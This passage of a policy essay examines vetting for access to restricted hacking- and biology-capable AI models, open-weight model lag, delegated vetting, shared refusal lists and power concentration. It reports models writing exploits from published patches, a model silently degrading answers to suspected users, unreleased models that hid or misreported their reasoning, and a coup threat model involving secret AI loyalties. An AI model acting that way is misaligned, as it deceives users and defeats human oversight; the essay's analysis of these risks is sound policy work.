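Employers reject most applicants for ordinary reasons, so nine offers from 88 applications does not mean that identity checks failed 10% of the time. But some of the employers were government contractors hiring for sensitive work, who have more reason than most to be careful. The borrowed clearance probably made the impostor look safer than an honest applicant without one.

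AI companies that ask for professional credentials face the same problem. Security certificates, publication records and background checks all describe a named person, so anyone who uses a respected researcher's identity also benefits from that researcher's reputation. A hardware login key doesn't solve this, because a willing accomplice can hand over the key or use it on someone else's behalf.

An impostor who gets a job at an approved security firm under a borrowed name can receive access as a member of its staff, and the AI company may never see them. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access, but in a case like Kurrle's the check would cover the man whose name was borrowed, not the impostor.

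The video call was more useful because it checked whether the worker was the person he claimed to be. An AI company could do the same for its most permissive tiers, with a short live call at admission and an unannounced one later. Calling every applicant for defensive work would be expensive, and many honest users would dislike it.

### What refused attackers can use instead

Rejecting a malicious applicant prevents harm only if the applicant has no other way to cause it. The most obvious substitute is an open-weight model, so the amount of misuse that vetting prevents depends on how far these models lag behind the restricted ones.

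Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of leading open-weight models in hacking at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

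GLM-5.2 was further behind on longer attacks. One test simulated a 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a real attack would be harder.

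By October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, scored 165 on Epoch's scale for hacking ability. About half a year later, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had almost matched it with a score of 160, but the best closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

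Other comparisons range from a narrow gap to a very wide one. In the evaluation company Vals' tests on simulated corporate networks, an OpenAI model from Daybreak completed 81% of the tasks and DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73%, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). But GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks in a test by the security lab Irregular, even though one success in repeated attempts was enough for credit. That was still the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

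*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. These tests used different models and tasks of different difficulty, and a weaker model can score nearly as well as a stronger one if the tasks are too easy to show the difference. DeepSeek's 73% therefore doesn't mean that it can do nine-tenths of what a restricted model can.

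Open-weight models are also cheap to run. Vals estimated that an attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts, which partly makes up for the model's lower skill.

There is much less evidence on biology. In August, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use tasks (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Neither closed model was reserved for vetted scientists, so GLM-5.2 may be further behind those that were, such as Mythos or GPT-Rosalind. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

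In the worked example, vetting cut dangerous access from 50 cases to 14, but substitution could greatly reduce that benefit. If an open-weight model could do what 80% of the 36 blocked people wanted, which is another assumed figure, vetting would prevent only about seven cases.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that powerful hacking tools can no longer be kept from criminals. This is largely true of ordinary crime. According to K-News, *Wired* found that hackers often use older models, open or closed, because they are cheaper and simpler. Withholding the newest model from hackers who don't need it does not prevent their attacks.

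The measured gaps between restricted and open-weight models are still large enough for vetting to matter. Some attacks need capabilities that only the restricted models have, so a criminal who wants to attempt one has to get past the vetting or wait for open-weight models to catch up. But the attackers who would attempt them are also the most likely to have the money and patience to steal a key or use someone else's identity. Vetting works best against people who need more than an open-weight model offers but cannot organise a serious fraud.

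### Vetting as a head start

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the strongest models. On this view, vetting is worthwhile even though everyone will eventually have the same abilities, and how much it helps depends on what defenders get done before then.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it and write, test and release a fix, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic normally allows maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. If a maintainer needs all of that time to release a fix, half of a six-month head start is gone before users can begin to update.

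Progress has been slower still in open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed were unpatched in November. In October, Anthropic started a programme that sends its engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The programme addresses the shortage of skilled staff, which a longer list of flaws would make worse.

Releasing a repair can also help attackers work out what the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox repairs, and the model produced working exploits for eight of the flaws. Anthropic also gave it 21 repairs to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but fewer of them.

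Later in the year, GLM-5.3 did something similar, and its users did not need to be vetted. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Any attacker could download the model, so the head start had disappeared for flaws like these.

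Attackers can already exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day. Digital Today relays two cases from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, one in which attackers took 20 hours and another in which they took less than ten. The cases do not establish that AI helped. But an organisation that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks in either case, however early a vetted defender had found the flaw.

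In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking capabilities, which gave defenders a little extra time (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Two weeks is enough to install existing updates, but rarely enough to find, repair and test everything a new model might attack.

In October, a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October" overloaded the specialists who respond to break-ins. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to fix the internet's software. He may be right, but if those people are already at their limit, finding more flaws earlier will not make anyone safer until they have time to repair them.

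Each new restricted model gives vetted defenders another head start. They now have GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2, so they may stay ahead even as open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview. An organisation that cannot install updates promptly benefits little from that lead.

In biology, where nobody can send out a patch, the time gained by restricting access is useful mainly for building other defences, such as screening DNA orders. If open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology, they could match the abilities that companies restrict today well before the new US screening policy is fully in force in October 2027.

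## Whether companies, outside bodies or governments should do the vetting

AI companies still make most admission decisions. The US government helps decide on the most sensitive uses, and outside bodies mainly supply evidence, such as the accreditation a testing firm shows Anthropic. Several proposals from 2026 would have a body other than the seller check applicants, which is known as delegated vetting. The table compares the three arrangements.

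| | AI company | Government | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | What customers ask its own models | Intelligence, criminal records, sanctions | The applicant's staff, methods and past conduct |
| What it gains | Sales if it admits; less risk, or one rival fewer, if it refuses | No sales if it admits; no blame if it refuses | Often fees from those it approves |
| Who hears an appeal | The company, if anyone | A court, if there is a formal decision | Usually a panel inside the body |
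| How fast it decides | Two days to several weeks | Often months | Weeks or months, but one decision can serve several companies |
| Who answers for a mistake | The company, mainly through its reputation | Officials, mostly politically | Usually whoever relied on the body |

### Companies that judge their own customers

Only the AI company sees what an approved customer does with the model, and it can close the account within minutes. Any other vetter would need the company's logs to notice that it had approved the wrong person. This is a strong reason to leave companies in charge of removing users, whoever approves them.

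AI companies have a conflict of interest when they decide whom to admit. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products, and Anthropic runs a biology laboratory, so some applicants are also competitors. There is no public evidence that either company has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but a rival refused without explanation could not rule it out.

Four employees of the US cable company Comcast make a similar complaint in an essay for Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme. They write that excluded organisations have to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships". They add that no AI company knows all the equipment that power grids, banks and phone networks use, so a private list of partners will leave gaps. Comcast would probably qualify under the criteria they suggest, but their point about gaps is sound.

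Companies also repeat each other's vetting. A security firm that wants models from both OpenAI and Anthropic has to go through it twice, and neither company necessarily learns what the other found.

### Governments with secret information

A government may know that a respectable laboratory works for a foreign weapons programme, which an AI company is unlikely to learn from an application. But intelligence agencies know much less about most applicants, such as a hospital's security team, and having no incriminating information about an applicant is weak evidence of good intentions.

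Officials also have a reason to refuse too often, because they may have to explain themselves to Congress if they approve an attacker, while few people will hear about a defender they turned down. They may also favour allies or companies that please the president. Outsiders cannot check for this if the criteria are secret, as they are for the US government's trusted partners.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts US practice with the European Union's. Under published law, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from AI developers and evaluate their models. These powers don't extend to choosing customers, but they show that a government can handle a security question under public rules. RUSI also warns that without a common standard, each AI company has to negotiate with its government alone and is easier to pressure.

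Government decisions can be slow. At the average pace of US export licences in 2025, an application would take two months, a third of a six-month head start. An applicant can challenge a formal refusal in court, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and US law makes it hard to win damages for an official's poor judgement.

### Outside bodies that already check others

CREST, an international membership body for security companies, accredits firms that do penetration testing. It audits their technical methods, quality processes and data handling, and charges them membership fees. In July 2026 it added an optional module on the responsible use of AI. The first ten firms to pass included some in Europe, India and the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. An AI company could use the result to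 learn about a firm's working methods, but not about each employee's intentions.

CREST gives rejected applicants specific reasons and a right of appeal, which is more than the AI companies promise. Under CREST's *Appeals Procedure for Member Companies and Training Providers* (2024), a committee drawn from the regional council reviews the case, and CREST's international council makes the final decision without seeing the applicant's name. Member firms elect the regional council, so some of the applicant's future competitors may choose the people who judge the appeal, though the applicant must agree to the committee's membership.

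The complaints system would be less useful to an AI company. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) covers complaints from a firm's clients and potential clients, and cases that CREST opens itself. A hospital that a tester attacked without permission is not a client, so it would depend on CREST to open a case. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks, but an AI company would need to suspend the tester long before that. A client that suffered a loss from a bad test would normally claim against the testing firm, with which it has a contract, not CREST.

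The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) decides which US brokerage firms may deal with the public, and it can fine or expel them. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that public members of FINRA's board must outnumber those from the industry, though critics worry that the public members' own interests may shift over time.

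FINRA has up to 180 days to decide on a new firm's application. A rejected firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Courts have generally protected FINRA from claims for damages over its regulatory decisions, so a firm that wins its appeal is admitted but usually isn't compensated for the business it lost.

The FATF's standards also allow a bank to rely on another regulated institution to identify a customer and the beneficial owner. The bank must obtain the information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents on request. It still has to monitor the account itself, and it remains responsible if the other institution made a mistake, though the two can agree between themselves who pays.

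In DNA synthesis, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, develops screening standards and software. Donors fund it, so it can give the software away, including to small suppliers. The supplier, not IBBIS, decides whether to ship to each customer and is responsible for that decision.

In all four cases, the harm from a bad approval normally falls on someone other than the checker. An AI company that stays responsible will want to repeat at least part of the check, so it saves less by delegating. It could ask the outside body to carry insurance, which might work for a stolen customer database, but no non-profit could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

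### Proposals for AI

The most detailed scheme, proposed in *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), is for biological AI tools. Researchers would apply through their university, hospital or company instead of directly to the tool's developer. The institution would confirm who they are and vouch for the project. The developer would keep a list of institutions it trusts and ask more of them for riskier tools. It might ask little for a small protein model, but limit a model that designs whole genomes to institutions with proven oversight. The developer would still screen the output and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated project.

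An institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people could lose access for everyone. This gives a university good reason to be careful, but it may make the university too cautious, like a bank that closes a small charity's account, because approving an unusual applicant puts all its other researchers' access at risk while turning one away does it almost no harm.

Applicants would still have to repeat the process for each developer that wanted its own evidence. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, an entry in a hackathon (a short programming competition), demonstrates a version of the single credential that IFP proposes. A reviewer examines the researcher once and signs the credential for a particular kind of work. Each company can then check that the credential is genuine and still valid without seeing the researcher's file.

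The software is probably the easier part. RAND's *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* examined a related idea, shared tamper-proof records of what people do with these tools, and found that the technical components already exist. The larger obstacles were that no organisation had been set up to run the system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions had little capacity to review the records.

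The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria, based on an organisation's function, for trusted partners in the US government's early-access scheme. Research centres that work for the government and take no money from AI developers would separately assess the models, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, but a water utility that officials turned down could compare itself with the published criteria.

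BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants government and industry to decide together who gets early access to the strongest security models. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals First* proposes a voluntary partnership between them, which would judge an applicant's trustworthiness, its technical ability and how many people its work protects. The partnership would also consider whether the applicant has enough "scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity", which suits large software companies better than a two-person firm. It would have to explain each refusal, but the plan includes no appeal. The partnership would drop a model from the scheme once similar ones were widely available.

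Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to a report in The Straits Times (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the body would follow FINRA's model but without government oversight, and could start by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its reported tasks do not include vetting customers, though it could later audit how its members vet theirs.

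The SEC can overturn FINRA's decisions, but no outsider could overturn the new body's decisions without an equivalent of the SEC. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but not as a substitute for public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the article, US allies probably would not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

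Others distrust the government more. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. But the independence of outside evaluators is also disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI safety.

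Legislators have also focused on assessing models rather than vetting customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills under which third parties would assess AI systems.

### Sharing refusals between companies

An applicant refused by one company can try another. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list to prevent this, so that someone who loses access to one tool for misuse also loses access to the others. AI companies already share some information of this kind. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share details of weaknesses, dangerous capabilities and threats, including "potential threat actors", according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. None of these categories explicitly covers applicants who only failed a check.

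Adding them would shut out many more honest people than malicious ones. Take the earlier example of 50 malicious and 9,950 honest applicants, and suppose that three companies each stop 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuse 10% of the honest ones. If everyone who is refused tries the next company, and the companies make their mistakes independently, about 14 malicious applicants are approved by at least one company and only about 10 honest people are refused by all three. If the list leads all three companies to honour the first refusal, five malicious applicants are approved, but 995 honest people are shut out.

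Real companies would make some of the same mistakes, such as distrusting the same unfamiliar ID, so the true difference is probably smaller. The difference is still a good reason for companies to share only confirmed misuse. Other companies don't need to know that an applicant could not find a referee.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors not to serve someone may be an illegal boycott. In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker, Harold Silver. The Supreme Court ruled in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that this broke antitrust law, because the exchange had given him no notice or hearing and had refused to explain its decision. AI companies that jointly exclude a security firm while selling competing products could face a similar claim.

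A list of named people also raises privacy problems. US banks have long shared records of closed accounts through a company called ChexSystems, and customers have a legal right to see their record and dispute errors. AI companies could give most people on their list the same rights. But showing a suspected spy the evidence might reveal how the company detected the activity. An independent reviewer could examine such evidence in confidence. Entries could also expire after a few years unless a company renewed them.

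US law also protects banks from liability for sharing suspicions of money laundering or terrorism if they meet certain conditions. Congress could give AI companies similar protection if they provide notice and a right of appeal.

### A researcher without an employer or a friendly government

Suppose a freelance security researcher has spent ten years reporting serious flaws under her own name. Her country has no close ties to the United States, though the AI companies sell their products there. She wants a model that will help her write exploits so she can prove the flaws are real.

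AI companies would give her the quickest answer. She could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, and her published work would count in her favour. But the tiers that allow exploit writing are closed to individuals, apart from rare exceptions at OpenAI. A biologist would have a harder time getting access, because OpenAI gives special access only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it.

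The US government probably knows nothing about her, and officials have little reason to take a risk for a foreigner. BSA's partnership would admit only organisations from "like-minded jurisdictions". Her own government could confirm her identity, but might also be the government most likely to demand her password.

An outside body could judge an applicant more fairly than a company could. CREST certifies individuals by examination, which would prove an applicant's skill but not their intentions. Under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a university could sponsor applicants and supervise their work, and an institution's unwillingness to sponsor someone would be treated as a sign of risk. That is unfair to people who have no contacts at a trusted university, who are common in the countries where the companies know the fewest institutions.

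CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccine development, faces this problem with an AI platform it is building for use during epidemics. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe stricter checks for riskier tools and "clear, objective criteria" set in advance. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants asked for a representative body to oversee decisions about whom to trust, and for those decisions to take account of local circumstances. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed rule that every applicant needs a biosafety committee is objective, but it excludes a careful laboratory in a country where few institutions have one.

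For the freelance researcher, the best arrangement would probably divide the vetting among several organizations. A regional body with reviewers who know her language and professional community could check her identity and contact the companies whose flaws she reported. The AI company could then start her with a few open-source projects, monitor her closely and widen her access if she reported what she found. The US government could object if it had specific information about her. If she appealed, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the objection. The AI company would stay responsible for what she did with the model, so it would have to accept more risk than it does now for a customer who pays very little.

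## Whether privileged access concentrates power

Whoever vets applicants also decides who gets abilities that other people lack. Critics of the access programmes worry that this makes a few organisations more powerful at everyone else's expense. Their argument has four premises:

1. A restricted capability gives its holders a real advantage.
2. A few people choose the holders.
3. Those people answer to no one for their choice.
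4. The holders can turn the advantage against those left out.

### How well the premises hold up

In April, the advantage looked large. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human bug hunters would struggle to find, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Such a lead may be small and brief, since Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber about as skilled as the public Astra, and open-weight models trail the restricted ones by roughly half a year. But six months is long enough to steal a rival's files or win its customers. The holder keeps those gains after everyone else catches up, and by then it may also have the next model.

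The claim that a few people choose who gets access was less true in December than in April. Individuals can now apply for the lower tiers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an applicant refused by one can try the other. Less has changed for the most permissive models, where two companies and some US officials still decide who can use them.

AI companies are accountable to others, since customers can leave, competition authorities can investigate and courts can hear lawsuits. Anthropic also said it chose its Glasswing partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. But the same would be true of many organisations outside the partnership, and they had nobody to appeal to.

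In June, it came out that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy its technology. Anthropic apologised on June 11, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. Public criticism therefore had some effect, but only after outsiders noticed the limits. The companies' accountability to others is weak and comes late, which is still a problem, though a smaller one than the critics claim.

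How far holders can use the advantage against others depends on who they are. The programmes forbid unauthorised attacks, but this does not fully answer the last premise, because a company can gain on a competitor without attacking it, and a government may be allowed to attack.

### Large companies and their smaller competitors

In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Singh argues that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller competitors could not, leaving the competitors' products easier to attack once the model became public. The partners also shared technical information and best practices in private. Singh could not tell how the decision to exclude Meta and Oracle was made.

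Whether this is illegal depends largely on who decided whom to exclude. US law usually lets a company choose its own customers, so Anthropic would face fairly little legal risk if it alone picked the partners. An agreement among the partners to keep competitors out would be much riskier. Singh treats the consortium as joint action but offers no evidence that its members agreed on whom to exclude.

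Shortly before Glasswing began, Barnett (2026) saw "little basis for antitrust intervention" in generative AI, partly because developers typically work with several platforms at once. That reasoning fits Glasswing poorly, because a small security firm that wanted a model like Mythos in April had almost nowhere else to get one.

### One state over others

In April, when only some US banks had Mythos, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, Michael Theurer, said European banks also needed it to protect themselves, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). The central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported.

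Patches partly address this complaint, since a German bank gets the same Windows updates as an American one. But without access, the German bank cannot use the model to search for vulnerabilities in the software it wrote itself.

In June, the US government cut off foreign users less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to institutions in 15 countries. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute came up at July's NATO summit in Ankara, but only in informal conversations.

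How much power this gives Washington depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. If the gap is small, a country that loses access can switch to an open-weight model and lose little. If the gap is large and progress is fast, the United States has both the incentive and the ability to keep the best systems for itself, and the world divides into countries with access and countries without it. The paper advises other countries to find a part of the AI supply chain that the United States needs, so that cutting them off would also hurt the United States.

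### Security agencies and citizens

Two sources quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview by April, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to a Financial Times report relayed in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then began looking for flaws in Microsoft's, and later explored using it for offensive operations.

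In August, a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's testing programme. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers.

This gives the NSA a conflict of interest. It can report a flaw so the vendor can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign target, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. Spying on foreign governments is part of the agency's job, and these reports contain no indication that it has used Mythos against Americans.

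Surveillance is harder to defend against than hacking because an agency can search messages it has already collected, and a software patch cannot protect the people who wrote them. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties when agencies collect foreign intelligence. British agencies do this kind of processing almost entirely in secret and are exempt from many AI rules, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. Citizens cannot tell how large the agencies' advantage is, so they cannot easily object to it.

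### AI companies and everyone else

Leaders and staff of AI companies can use models that no customer can apply for. In August, Anthropic described one called "Model 2". Staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, AI agent work and data generation, and noticed improvements on many tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. Model 2 was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been over Opus 4.6, so the in-house lead was probably modest at that point.

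By November, the gap between AI companies' internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had reportedly used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

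One option under discussion is for AI companies to keep their models in-house and sell outsiders products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit, but each company would decide which questions its best model was used to answer. It could also design drugs, write software or trade shares with a model that its competitors in those industries could not buy.

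Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, but the company can still misuse it. Several of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

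The companies may not hold all the power these models could provide. The same sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that sometimes hid or misreported their reasoning. An executive cannot rely on such a model to carry out a secret plan, but it can still do a great deal of ordinary work, which may be enough for a commercial advantage.

### From an advantage to a coup

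*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes the strongest form of the power argument. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. AI that can do their work removes this obstacle.

The report describes three routes to concentrated power. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could give the AI a secret loyalty that survives testing. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion.

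Exclusive access would come about in stages. First, AI would take over AI research, letting one project pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders, or officials who control it, would then keep the best systems for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. They could use these systems to develop weapons without human engineers or to hack into the military's automated equipment. They could also use them more quietly, to plan a political campaign or find loopholes in a constitution.

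The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%. This estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, so it deserves little weight. The conditions are more useful because people can check them one by one.

| Condition for a coup through exclusive access | Do the vetted tiers meet it in December 2026? |
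|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion | Partly, for hacking |
| One project far ahead of its rivals | No; OpenAI and Anthropic both have models with advanced hacking skills, and open-weight models follow |
| Use limited to a handful of people | No; Glasswing alone grew to about 200 organisations |
| AI that can replace the people who might refuse | Partly, in programming; hardly at all in armed forces |
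| No safeguards or monitoring outside the group's control | No; AI companies monitor their customers and block some requests in every tier |

Unreleased models come closer to concentrating power. A company's leaders can decide which staff use them and with what safeguards, and no outside supplier monitors that use. Leaders also have less need for human colleagues, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. But two rival companies have such models, and neither has armed forces.

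Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In Qureshi's account of an interview with her, she doubts that checks and balances built for human speeds will keep working against "vast AI workforces". An elite would not need to abolish elections if it could act faster than courts and parliaments could respond. This scenario requires fewer conditions than a coup and no open lawbreaking, so it seems more realistic.

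### What general release would do

Releasing the models to everyone is the simplest alternative if vetted access concentrates power, but it would also give power to criminals and hostile states, who are among those most likely to abuse it. In June, officials from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was about to "supercharge" offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). A gang that can shut down a hospital has power over its patients, who have no say in how the gang uses it.

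People without access still benefit when defenders have it. Everyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes that Mozilla made after researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the browser. This is the best defence of Glasswing's bias towards large companies, since a fix by Microsoft or Apple reaches far more people than one by a small firm. But many of the flaws Glasswing found are still unpatched.

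Restricting access can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Security specialists made this complaint during the June export controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

Open-weight models limit how long anyone with privileged access stays ahead. This limit is less reliable than the measured lag suggests, because outsiders measure the lag using models they can test. Open-weight models could be much further behind a model that has never left the company. Winter-Levy and colleagues also describe a future in which AI companies learn to prevent distillation, which would make it harder for others to catch up.

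The case for restriction is therefore strongest when it covers a specific dangerous skill, such as writing exploits, and lasts only while defenders repair their systems. The case is much weaker for letting an AI company keep a generally superior model to itself for years.

### Limiting the advantage

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest remedy. Anthropic publishes the entry conditions for its three tiers, and the US government could do the same for its trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends. Outsiders also need to know who was admitted. A full list of members would expose favouritism, but hackers could use it to choose which firms to break into. AI companies could instead publish the number of members by country, industry and size, and name the members after a delay.

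The lists would give outsiders no influence over the choice. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, want workers and watchdogs to take part in making it.

Time limits would address the advantage over smaller competitors. Singh suggests using the US Justice Department's business review process, in which companies describe a planned collaboration and the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The review could cover how long exclusive access lasts, what the partners may tell each other, and whether they use the model to improve products rather than secure them. The department handled such requests quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable letter from the department doesn't rule out a later lawsuit, but it makes one much less likely.

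A fixed deadline for widening access could force a company to release something dangerous. It would be safer to require the company to admit a wider group of vetted users after, say, three months, unless it convinces an independent reviewer that doing so would cause serious harm. Deadlines suit biological capabilities less well than cyber capabilities, because a delay gives developers time to patch software but does not produce a similar fix for biological threats.

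Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems among several independent institutions, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If a president's staff can use AI to find loopholes in the law, a legislature and its auditors could use an equally good model to find them first. Sharing access is the most direct way to counter the concentration of power, but every new account is another possible source of leaks. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.1% per account per year, 1,000 extra accounts would add about one leak a year.

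A promise of access gives allied states little security if Washington can withdraw it at short notice. A written agreement could require Washington to give notice and reasons, except in emergencies. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that middle powers are stronger against cyber threats when they work together. They could ask for shared access through one well-secured institution, which would also leave fewer accounts to protect. They would still have to agree on which governments to include and what to do if a member stops being democratic.

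Independently held logs would help most in overseeing security agencies. A court or a legislative committee with security clearance could hold records of which officials used a restricted model and for what purpose, and choose a sample to examine. Logs make it riskier for an official to run an illegal search secretly, though they cannot stop a government that is prepared to ignore the law.

Most of these remedies don't apply to models that an AI company keeps for internal use, because there are no members to list and no period of exclusive access to end. Independent logs still could. The company could let an outside auditor see who uses the model without safeguards, including its own executives, and require a second person to approve such use. The auditor would also need a way to report problems to someone other than the executives being checked.
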